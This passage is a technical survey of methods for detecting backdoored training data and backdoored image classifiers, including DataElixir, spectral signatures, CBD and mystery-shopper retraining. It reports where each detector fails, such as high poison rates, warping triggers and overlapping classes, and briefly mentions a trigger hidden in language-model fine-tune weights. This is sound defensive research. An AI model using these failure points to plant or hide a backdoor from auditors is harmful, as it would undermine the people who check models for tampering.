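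DataElixir does this five times in succession for every training image and keeps ten pictures from the end of each round. These 50 pictures form the image's candidate set, and a network trained on the suspect data classifies all of them. DataElixir treats the image as anomalous if the second most common predicted class occurs at least five times, or if the predicted classes match each other but not the image's label.

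DataElixir then looks for the target class. For each label $y$, it pools the candidate sets of all the anomalous images with that label and computes the share $p_c$ of answers for each class $c$. The entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how widely the answers are spread. Poisoned images come from many classes, and the answers return to those classes once the trigger is gone, so the target class should have high entropy. DataElixir also computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, between these answers and an ideal distribution in which every answer is the same. If that answer is $y$ and the divergence is taken in the direction that keeps it finite, it equals $-\log p_y$. This is 0.22 if 80% of the answers still match the label and 2.30 if 10% do. A label whose value is far from those of the other labels is probably the target class.

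The ideal distribution serves as the clean expectation without having to be estimated. However, the method relies on the diffusion model for trusted information, so that model should be trained on clean data of a similar kind. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained it on images with the same patch as the suspect data, 99.76% of triggered inputs still received the target class after cleaning and retraining, compared with 0.73% when the diffusion model was clean. The contaminated diffusion model still worked against four attacks that used other triggers.

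In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned, DataElixir found 97.9% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones, averaged over eight attacks. Activation clustering found 48.5% and wrongly flagged 48.7% in the same experiments, which is about as good as discarding half of every class at random. Chen and colleagues had obtained near-perfect separation with activation clustering on handwritten digits.

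### Two class-based checks on X-rays and photographs

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) combines activation clustering with spectral signatures, a 2018 method that also examines one class at a time. The auditor subtracts the class's average activations from those of each image and finds the direction in which the images differ most. Each image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. If poisoned images lie far from the rest of the class, they should get the highest scores.

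Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The fused score averages this flag (0 or 1) and the image's spectral rank within its class. Tamang tested it on PneumoniaMNIST, 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, and on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Each experiment had five training runs that differed only in random seed. The trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square.

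The table arranges the results by the share of the target class that was poison, calculated from the class sizes. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | Poison in the training set | Poison in the target class | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
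| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.0% |

On the X-rays, the fused score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. That improves on the spectral score, but clustering alone already found nearly all the poison, so the fusion may have added little. In the run that Tamang reproduces, a stricter rule that flags an image only if both methods flag it found 61.7% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone found all of them. Neither produced false positives.

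Both methods failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered inputs. Clustering probably failed because of the 35% limit. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 adds 5,000 images to a class of 5,000, so even if k-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, the smaller cluster would be too large to flag. It would exceed the limit once slightly more than 5% of the training set was poisoned. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the images.

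Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but the cause may be that the score depends on distance from the class average, which the poison shifts. If a tenth of the class is poison, the average stays close to the honest images, and the poisoned ones are about nine times as far away. If half the class is poison, the average lies midway between the two groups, so squared distance does not separate them. The AUROC falls steadily as the target class fills with poison, which fits this explanation.

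Clustering sometimes flagged images in clean data. It raised no false alarms in five runs on unpoisoned X-rays or in three of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, but the other two CIFAR-10 runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, which is 3.46% and 3.00% of the honest images. Only the random seed differed between the CIFAR-10 runs, so an auditor who ran the check once could get either result on the same data. Tamang suggests that some runs may split a class along natural lines, for example into near-duplicates or visual subtypes, but did not establish the cause.

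### The same statistic in different feature spaces

All of these methods except Curie use a network trained on the suspect data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested how this affects checks for wrong labels. It varied the features while keeping the altered labels and the statistics fixed. The attacks flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and did not change the images.

One of its statistics is neighbour disagreement, the neighbour check described earlier. For image $i$ the score is

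$$D_i = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ in } N_i \text{ with } y_j \neq y_i}{k}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of $k$ images nearest to image $i$, and $y_j$ is the suspect label of image $j$. The study used $k=20$. The formula averages labels over a small cell centred on each image and uses the image's own label in place of the average expected from clean data.

In the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, 0.967 with features from DINOv2 and 0.995 with features from a network trained on clean labels. The study kept DINOv2 frozen, without further training. The clean-label network is only a control, since a defender with clean labels for every image would have nothing to audit.

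The study also compared each image with class prototypes, which are the average features of all images with a given label. An image is suspicious if it lies closer to another class's prototype than to its own. Since the flips also distort the prototypes, a trimmed version recomputes each one without the 20% of images farthest from it. On the features of the poisoned network, the prototype check scored an AUROC of only 0.511 for the dogs, so the failure was not limited to counting neighbours.

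AUROC overstates how well the frozen features work in practice, because only 3% of the labels are wrong. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) averages the share of flagged images that are altered as the auditor works down the list. Random guessing would score about 0.03. For the dogs, the AUPRC of neighbour disagreement rose from 0.05 on the poisoned network's features to 0.35 on DINOv2's, and that of the trimmed prototype check rose from 0.04 to 0.73. A larger DINOv2 model raised these to 0.52 and 0.87.

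The poisoned network's loss, which measures how badly its answer fits each label, was slightly more informative about which labels had been flipped than its features were, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dogs. But an auditor using the loss to catch 90% of the flips would also have to delete 29,393 images whose labels had not been flipped.

### What the filters delete and what attack survives

To test whether detection gives protection, the study deleted the most suspicious images, trained a new network on the rest and measured the attack success rate. It compared the trimmed prototype check on frozen features with SPECTRE, which FLIP's inventors recommend as a defence against their attack. SPECTRE builds on spectral signatures. It estimates the normal variation within each class using methods that a minority of bad points cannot distort much, then rescales the features so that this variation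 is equal in every direction, which makes an unusual group stand out.

SPECTRE uses the features of the poisoned network and ranks images within a class. A defender who does not know the target class has to delete the same share of every class, which was 20% in the study. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
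|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both filters stopped the truck attack, but SPECTRE deleted more than three times as many images. To catch 90% of the flips, SPECTRE would have to delete 8,555 honest images and the prototype check 69. For the dogs, SPECTRE did not reach 90% even after deleting half of every class, while the prototype check reached it after deleting 2,082 honest images. Setting these cut-offs requires knowing which labels are wrong, so they are useful for comparing the filters, but a defender could not choose them. SPECTRE does worse partly because it is not given the target class.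 If it were given the target class, "cat", it would catch 82.8% of the flips while deleting 1,739 honest images, which is close to the prototype check's result.

The prototype check left an attack success rate of 24.3% on the dogs. About six of those percentage points are ordinary confusion, because a network trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, and the rest come from the backdoor. The backdoor may have survived because the classes overlap. In DINOv2's features, no truck has a neighbourhood that is at least half deer, but 265 dogs have one that is at least half cats, so a wrong label on one of these dogs looks normal. Two other pairs of overlapping classes, cars relabelled as trucks and cats relabelled as dogs, also kept an attack success rate of about 24% after filtering. The study retrained on only one pair without overlap, so the link is plausible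 but not well tested.

### Why a better score can leave a worse model

The study also tested five filters on the dog attack, using the same frozen features and deleting 2,728 images with each. The similarity margin refines neighbour disagreement by accounting for how similar the neighbours are. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities.

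| Filter | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Similarity margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

The two prototype filters have the lowest AUROCs but leave the safest models. This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the filter deletes only the top 5.5%. Suppose a filter ranked 2,425 honest images first, then all 1,500 flips, then the other 46,075 honest images. Its AUROC would be 0.95, because each flip would outrank 95% of the honest images, but deleting the top 2,425 images would remove no flips. AUPRC gives much more weight to the top of the ranking, and it separates the prototype filters from the other three.

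AUPRC did not predict every result either. The similarity margin had a higher AUPRC than neighbour disagreement but left a slightly stronger attack, and trimming the prototypes had the same effect. These differences are about three percentage points and could be due to chance, since the trimmed filter's attack success rate varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The difference between 25.7% for the trimmed prototypes and 67.3% for Confident Learning is far too large to be due to chance.

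Another reason is that deleting more flips does not weaken a backdoor proportionally. In a separate experiment, where the attacker chose flips to avoid the prototype check, one filter caught 45.0% of them and another 28.4%, yet the attack success rates after retraining differed by only about two percentage points. A detection score counts every flip equally, but the backdoor depends on what the network can still learn from the remaining flips. An auditor who can retrain should therefore judge a filter by the retrained model.

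### Features for a label-average partition

None of these experiments ran the label-average test, but they are relevant to how an auditor should build its cells. Suppose a cell of 400 images, built from features that never depended on the suspect labels, contains 380 dogs and 20 cats, so the clean expectation for "cat" is 5%. The attack relabelled about 28% of the dogs in CIFAR-10. At that rate, 108 of the dogs in this cell would be labelled "cat", raising the share of "cat" labels to 32%. If the auditor knew the clean expectation, the $z$ for the cell would be about 25.

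Suppose the auditor builds the cells from a network trained on the altered labels, and that training has moved all 108 dogs in among the cats. The original cell keeps 292 images, of which 20, or 7%, are labeled "cat", and $z$ falls to about 1.5. The cell that received the dogs has almost entirely "cat" labels, as expected for a cell of cats. Trusted labels would not solve this problem, because a reference dog that never had a wrong label during training would probably stay with the other dogs, and the expected share of "cat" labels in the cat cell would remain close to 100%. An auditor who knew that all the classes should be the same size would notice about 6,500 "cat" labels instead of 5,000, but that total would not show which images to inspect.

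Features fitted to the suspect labels do help with other kinds of check. Activation clustering looks for a separate group inside a class rather than comparing each image with its label. Within the "cat" class, it had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. One possible explanation for both this result and the failure of neighbour disagreement is that the relabelled dogs move next to the cats but stay together as a group. Each dog would then have neighbours with the same wrong label, but splitting the class in two could still find the group.

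*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the suspect network's features, but with 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, the method finds the weighted average of the features of trusted images from the same class that is closest to the suspect image's features, and subtracts it from them. It then looks for a shift that many of the remainders in a class share. Over twelve attacks and three datasets, it found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. All of the attacks altered images, which gave the network a trigger to learn, so the results do not show whether the method would find flipped labels on unaltered images.

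The auditor should therefore choose the encoder for a label-average partition before looking at the suspect labels, and keep it frozen. *SAGE* (2026) does this in a different detector, which trains its own encoder on a separate image collection and then compares suspect images with a small verified set. But a frozen encoder can still be the wrong choice. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for paired images and text, caught the poison from three attacks equally well with each of four sets of encoders. Against another attack, the share of poison it caught fell from 100% to 1% when one version of the public encoder CLIP replaced another. Against yet another, the same change raised the share from 0% to 99.58%.

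DINOv2 was also an unusually good match for CIFAR-10. In DINOv2's feature space, an image's nearest neighbours predict its class correctly 96.3% of the time, probably because DINOv2 learned from similar web photographs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* did not test medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection, but names them as areas where images might not group by class in this way. An auditor with a clean reference set can check this in advance by measuring how often the neighbours of a trusted image share its label. If they often do not, the cells will contain mixed labels, and the label-average test will detect nothing until many more labels have been altered.

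## Testing a trained classifier without its training data

A customer auditing a downloaded classifier has no training labels to average. They can run it on any input and may have a small set of clean, labelled examples, but a backdoor barely changes the classifier's answers on those. They can average its answers on distorted versions of the examples, or compare its raw scores with those of other classifiers. Either way, they need models they trust to estimate what a clean classifier would output. They can train small stand-in models on the clean examples or, if they have the original data and training settings, retrain the classifier on trusted machines.

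### Averaging the answers around clean images

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, adapted label averaging to finished models. CBD stands for certified backdoor detector. An attacker wants a trigger to keep working when a picture is blurred or noisy, so a backdoored classifier should return the target class for most images close to a triggered one. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, some of those images are also close to the clean original, and random noise added to the original will often produce one of them. CBD measures how often this happens:

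1. Choose one clean image from each of the $K$ classes, making sure that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. Make 1,024 copies of each image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
3. Record the share of each class among the classifier's answers for each image.
4. Average these shares over the $K$ images and take the largest average.

The result is the local dominant probability (LDP):

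$$s = \max_c \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c(x_k), \qquad p_c(x) = \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c].$$

The noisy copies of one image act as a cell, and $p_c(x_k)$ is the cell label average for class $c$. Suppose there are four classes and the noise is mild. A clean classifier assigns nearly all the copies their original label, so each class receives about a quarter of the predictions and the LDP is about 0.25. If a backdoor makes the classifier assign 40% of the copies from the other three classes to class 4, the average for class 4 rises to $(3 \times 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55$.

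In practice the noise is much stronger. Xiang and colleagues increase $\sigma$ until, on average, fewer than 10% of the copies keep their original class. With this much noise, even a clean classifier may favour one class. Clean models trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten classes, had an average LDP of 0.445, although the minimum possible was 0.1. The auditor therefore can't derive the LDP expected from a clean model from the number of classes and has to measure it on clean models.

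### Shadow models and conformal prediction

A shadow model is one that the auditor trains to imitate the suspect classifier. CBD's shadow models have the same architecture as the suspect but are trained only on the auditor's small clean set, so they are uncompromised and less accurate. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 of them for most datasets and computed the LDP of each.

CBD then uses conformal prediction, which converts a score into a p-value by ranking it among scores from known cases. This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that an uncompromised classifier's score follows the same distribution as the known scores. With 100 shadow models and a 5% threshold, CBD flags the suspect classifier if its LDP is higher than those of at least 95 shadow models.

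Shadow models are trained on less data than real classifiers, and some have very high LDPs. These high values raise the detection threshold and can hide a backdoor. CBD lets the auditor treat the $m$ highest shadow values as outliers. With $m=20$, a classifier is flagged if its LDP exceeds at least 76 of the 100 shadow values. If clean classifiers had the same LDP distribution as the shadow models, the expected false positive rate per model would rise from about 6% to about 25%. Xiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false positive rate, assuming that clean classifiers tend to have lower LDPs than shadow models. The assumption held on the four datasets they checked.

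### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate states which backdoors CBD is certain to flag. It depends on two properties of the trigger. Its robustness $\pi$ is the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still receive the target class, taking the lowest share among the $K$ images. Its size $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between a clean image and its triggered version, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. If $S$ is the LDP that a suspect must exceed, CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor when

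$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-S) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

The proof compares the noisy copies of a triggered image with those of the clean image. Both sets have the same random spread, and their centres are at most $\Delta$ apart. A shift that large can lower the target class's share by only a limited amount. If the share stays above $S$ for every clean image, the average does too, and CBD raises an alarm.

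Suppose $\sigma=1$, $S=0.4$ and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers a trigger with a robustness of 0.95 up to a size of 1.9, but one with a robustness of 0.6 only up to 0.5. A 3×3 square that changes each of its 27 colour values by half the full range has a size of 2.6, so the guarantee doesn't cover it at either robustness, though CBD may still detect it.

An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't check whether the condition holds for a particular attack. If CBD raises no alarm, the auditor can rule out only backdoors that satisfy the condition. The certificate also applies to the model as a whole and doesn't identify altered training examples. *RPP* (2026) offers a guarantee for detecting poisoned examples, but its method requires the training data.

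### How often CBD detects backdoors

Xiang and colleagues first tested CBD against random, faint triggers of size at most 0.75, using 50 attacks and 50 honest models per dataset. At the best settings, CBD detected every attack on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet (200 classes). In the same order, the certificate covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks, and CBD flagged 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% of the honest models.

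They then tested three standard triggers: a small noisy patch, a faint chessboard pattern over the image, and a noise pattern blended into the whole image. They used 20 backdoored models for each trigger and dataset. The table gives the share of backdoored models that CBD detected, with the share covered by the certificate in brackets.

| Dataset | Shadow values treated as outliers | Patch | Chessboard | Blended noise | Honest models flagged |
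|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | None | 75% (5%) | 95% (80%) | 80% (20%) | 0% |
| GTSRB | Top 20% | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
| SVHN | None | 75% (45%) | 100% (100%) | 80% (75%) | 0% |
| SVHN | Top 20% | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 50% (5%) | 100% (90%) | 45% (30%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top 20% | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

The certificate covers few of the patch attacks on traffic signs, and Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, treating the top 20% of shadow values as outliers improves detection, but CBD then flags a quarter of the honest models. An auditor might not choose that setting, since a simple outlier rule that Xiang and colleagues suggest would remove only 1% of the values. With that rule, the results would probably be close to those in the row marked "None", where CBD misses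 about half of the patch and blended-noise attacks.

Each backdoor in the random-trigger tests worked on at least 90% of triggered images, and the attackers had poisoned between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training set. Detection may be harder when they poison less. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the detector UNICORN against patch attacks fell from 95% at 5% poisoning to 54% at 0.1%, and that of another detector, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%. The lowest poisoning rate for CBD's three standard triggers was 0.4%, for the patch on SVHN, so these tests don't show how well CBD would perform at 0.1%.

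### Retraining the model as a mystery shopper

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, assume an auditor with more resources. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models. It sends the company a dataset and a recipe (the architecture and training settings), then checks the returned model for a backdoor. The authority can't just repeat the training and compare weights, because parallel computation and rounding make the weights differ even when the company follows the recipe honestly, and a dishonest company could hide a backdoor among these differences.

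Berta and colleagues look for semantic backdoors, which respond to a whole category of natural images from outside the task rather than to an added pattern. For example, one of their CIFAR-10 models classified pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". They created these backdoors by adding images from an unrelated category to the training examples of one class.

The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models, using different random seeds. It doesn't need to know which category the company might have used. It then runs the suspect and the clean reference models on the same query images and compares their logits, the raw scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. For each image, the difference between two models is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between their lists of logits. The distance between the two models is the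 standard deviation of these differences over all the images. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority flags the suspect if this score exceeds a threshold.

The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by Youden's J:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1.$$

TPR is the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and TNR is the share of clean models that it passes. A perfect test has a J of 1, random guessing gives an average of 0, and a negative J means the test does worse than guessing. With 14 models of each kind, 26 correct decisions out of 28 give a J of 0.86.

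### Which images to use as queries

Berta and colleagues compared five kinds of query image: training images, test images, random noise, adversarial images and inverted images. Adversarial images are test images with small changes chosen to make the model misclassify them. Inverted images are generated so that the suspect model confidently assigns them to a class even though its internal features for them differ from those for real members of the class. For the model with the fruit backdoor, the inverted "horse" images looked like fruit.

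Each of the 28 models was tested in turn as the suspect, with the threshold set from the other 27. The table gives J for ordinary training on four datasets. Imagenette has ten varied classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, Imagewoof has dog breeds, and the VGGFace2 task was to recognise 100 people.

| Query images | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
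| Adversarial | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Test | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

The best kind of query differs between datasets. On VGGFace2, inverted images led to the right decision in only 15 of 28 cases, about the same as guessing, while training images did so in 24. Berta and colleagues suggest that the cause may be ordinary training, but say this needs further study. The type of backdoor may also matter, since the extra images in this task were faces of another person, which probably resemble the training images much more than fruit resembles horses. Such a backdoor is also a realistic threat because it could let an outsider pass as an authorised user.

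These figures are imprecise because they come from only 28 models. Berta and colleagues calculate that a J of 0.36 is just high enough to rule out guessing at the 5% level, and that the true value behind a J of 0.71 could be as low as 0.40. Their calculation treats the 28 decisions as independent, although they all rely on nearly the same pool. Picking the best of five query types after seeing the results also makes them look better. An authority can compare query types on its own pool in advance, but it should check its choice on models it didn't use for the comparison.

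Results improved when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to make it err. On CIFAR-10, both test and adversarial images then separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. On Imagenette, both separated them perfectly with the weaker of two training strengths and reached 0.86 with the stronger. Berta and colleagues did not try adversarial training on VGGFace2 or Imagewoof. They recommend combining it with inverted images as queries, because these worked best when the company knew about the test and tried to evade it.

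Ordinary test images can work as queries because the test compares all the logits, which can change even when the highest-scoring class stays the same.

### Shadow models compared with retrained reference models

Shadow models take less computation than Berta and colleagues' method. On one RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, training a shadow model for traffic signs took 39 seconds and computing its LDP took another 8, so 100 of them would take about 80 minutes. For TinyImageNet, 50 would take about 35 hours. CBD detected backdoors at similar rates with ten shadow models. Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, because it needs a pool of models and adversarial training. An auditor can reuse the shadow models for other suspects in the same domain, and the authority can reuse its thresholds as long as the companies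 don't learn which task it uses.

CBD also requires less access. The auditor needs a small clean dataset, the suspect's architecture and its output labels. The mystery shopper needs the full training set, the training recipe, the suspect's logits and access to the model's internals to generate inverted images. Because it needs the training set, the mystery shopper can't test services that train on their own private data.

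However, a defender with more access can better estimate how a clean classifier would behave. Reference models learn from the same data the suspect classifier should have learned from, while shadow models learn from much less. When Xiang and colleagues reduced the shadow models' training data to 100 images per class, detection of patch attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 35% with the same share of outliers removed.

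Reference models are useful only if the company followed the recipe. Berta and colleagues warn that a company could fail the test without having planted a backdoor if it trained for less time to save money. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found a similar problem in a detector that compares changes in the weights of language models. The detector flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms.

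The two methods also miss different attacks. CBD misses WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly, because noise destroys the effect of the trigger. Xiang and colleagues point out that a user could disable such a backdoor by adding noise and taking a majority vote, but would have to do this for every input. They also exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes. CBD would probably miss semantic backdoors as well, since adding noise to a picture of a horse is unlikely to produce anything close to a picture of fruit, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this.

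Berta and colleagues tested only semantic backdoors, so their results don't show whether retrained models would reveal a pattern trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. They suggest also using existing detectors for pattern triggers. A company that recognises the mystery shopper can also train that shopper's model without a backdoor, so passing the test doesn't show that other customers' models are clean. CBD, by contrast, can examine the model that a customer intends to use.

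### If the auditor cannot train other models

Some auditors have neither the data nor the computing power to train comparison models. For object detectors, which locate and classify objects in images, the class frequencies in the training data can indicate what to expect from a clean model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, run a detector on clean images, count its tentative predictions for each class before the final filtering step, and compare the shares with those frequencies. The AUROC for separating backdoored from honest models was between 0.91 and 1.00 in twelve combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, and averaged 0.87 in 18 further settings.

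Weak predictions were important to this result. With one of the two architectures, accuracy on the smaller dataset fell from 96.3% to 71.3% when Wang and colleagues discarded predictions with a confidence below 5% instead of 0.05%. A backdoor can therefore leave traces in a model's weak predictions on clean images that don't appear in its final answers. But the attacks in the main tests disrupted every object in a scene, and an attack on stop signs alone might leave a fainter trace.

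*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is for a customer who has one sealed model and a few clean samples. It searches for a trigger by randomly changing a candidate and usually keeping changes that make the model assign more images to one class. It flags the model if some trigger works on more than 95% of images. It detects WaNet, which CBD misses. The best warping triggers had an average success score of at least 97.8% on backdoored models and at most 48.1% on models without a backdoor.

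The customer has to specify the general type of trigger to search for. Also, an honest classifier can have a weakness that looks like a backdoor. In a test with handwritten digits, for example, some patches were large enough to redraw part of a digit, and other digits were easy to turn into an 8. The AUROC for patch attacks was 0.9 on that dataset and 1.0 on the others.

If the auditor can read the weights, the check can be much faster. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual values in the final layer alone, without running the model on any images. It reports detecting 97.17% of backdoored models and flagging 0.95% of clean ones, at about a millisecond per model. The method still needs a stored distribution of scores from clean models for comparison.

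## Disagreement between kernels

The label-average test can miss altered labels confined to a small part of a cell. The kernel check compares label estimates made over several distances and uses no fixed cells.

Each part of the check appears in published work, but no published experiment seems to test the combination on poisoned data. The check, the two-radius example and the calculations about honest boundaries therefore come from working through the definitions, while the experimental results come from tests of related methods.

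### Estimating a label from similar inputs

The kernel estimate at an input $x$ is the average of the nearby labels, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat m_h(x) = \frac{\sum_i K\!\left(d(x,x_i)/h\right)\,y_i}{\sum_i K\!\left(d(x,x_i)/h\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs in the feature space, $h$ is the bandwidth, and $K$ turns distance into similarity. If three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and labels of 1, 0 and 0, the estimate is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. This formula is called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (2024) uses it to estimate the best possible classifier's false positive rate from noisy labels.

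With several kernels, the auditor gets several estimates $\hat m_1(x), \dots, \hat m_J(x)$. A simple measure of kernel disagreement is the gap between the highest and the lowest:

$$D(x) = \max_j \hat m_j(x) - \min_j \hat m_j(x).$$

A partition is a special case of a kernel, in which the similarity of two inputs is 1 if they share a cell and 0 if they don't. The numerator then counts the labels equal to 1 in the cell of $x$, and the denominator counts all the labels there, so the estimate is the average label in the cell. If the auditor divides each cell into smaller ones, the two partitions give two kernels, and their disagreement is the gap between the average in a small cell and the average in the larger cell that contains it.

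### A pocket of nine altered labels

Suppose a kernel gives a weight of 1 to every point within some radius of $x$ and 0 to all others. A short radius contains 12 points. An attacker has changed the labels of nine of them from 0 to 1, and the other three have their original labels of 0. A long radius contains 200 points, including those 12, and 19 of the 200 have the label 1. The short kernel gives an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75, and the long one gives 19/200, or 0.095, so their disagreement is 0.655.

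The table adds a middle radius and shows what each kernel would give without the nine flips.

| Radius | Points | Labels of 1 | Estimate | Estimate without the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Long | 200 | 19 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

The flips move the long estimate by only 4.5 percentage points, so the auditor can use it in place of the clean expectation. The estimate requires no trusted labels, but it fails if the attacker also controls much of the larger neighbourhood.

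The short radius has to match the pocket. With 60 points in the smaller neighbourhood, the disagreement with the long kernel would be about 0.1, which is easy to overlook. With only two points, the estimate could be only 0, 0.5 or 1, and chance would decide much of it. For two such neighbourhoods, one inside the other, with $n_s$ and $n_l$ points and an honest label average of $m$ throughout, the typical size of a chance gap is

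$$\sqrt{m(1-m)\left(\frac{1}{n_s}-\frac{1}{n_l}\right)}.$$

The formula has a minus sign where the label-average test has a plus, because the two samples overlap. If honest labels are an even mixture of zeros and ones, the average labels in neighbourhoods of 12 and 200 points typically differ by 0.14, and a gap of 0.28 would not be unusual.

A gap of 0.655 is far larger than that. If the 19 labels of 1 were scattered at random over the 200 points, nine or more would fall among the nearest 12 about once in 67 million cases. But classifiers work because similar inputs tend to share a label, so honest labels are not scattered at random.

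### Honest boundaries also make kernels disagree

Kernels can disagree even when every label is right. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a plane, a straight line separates the two classes, and an input lies one short radius from the line. Every point within the short radius belongs to the input's class, but about 35% of those within the long radius lie across the line, so the kernels disagree by 0.35.

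A small group of correctly labelled examples can produce a larger disagreement than the attacker caused. Suppose 12 genuine speed-limit signs of an unusual design are clustered among 188 warning signs. The short kernel gives a "speed limit" share of 1.0 and the long one gives 0.06, a disagreement of 0.94.

On clean data, kernels agree only where the probability of each label changes slowly. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* assumes that the probability of label 1 differs between two inputs by at most $C\,d^{\beta}$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If a kernel gives no weight to points beyond its bandwidth $h$, its average estimate is wrong by at most $C h^{\beta}$. Apart from sampling noise, the estimates from two such kernels with bandwidths $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore differ by at most $C(h_1^{\beta}+h_2^{\beta})$.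 At a sharp boundary, the probability jumps over a tiny distance, so $C$ must be very large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

So the auditor has to compare the disagreement with its size on clean data. One way is to compute $D(x)$ throughout the clean reference set and flag only suspect inputs whose $D(x)$ exceeds, say, 99% of those values. This is crude because if more than 1% of clean inputs lie in small groups like the unusual signs, the threshold rises above 0.655 and the attack goes unnoticed. The reference set should also be the same size as the suspect data, or the auditor should thin the suspect data to match. A smaller set has fewer points within the short radius, so chance alone makes its kernels disagree more.

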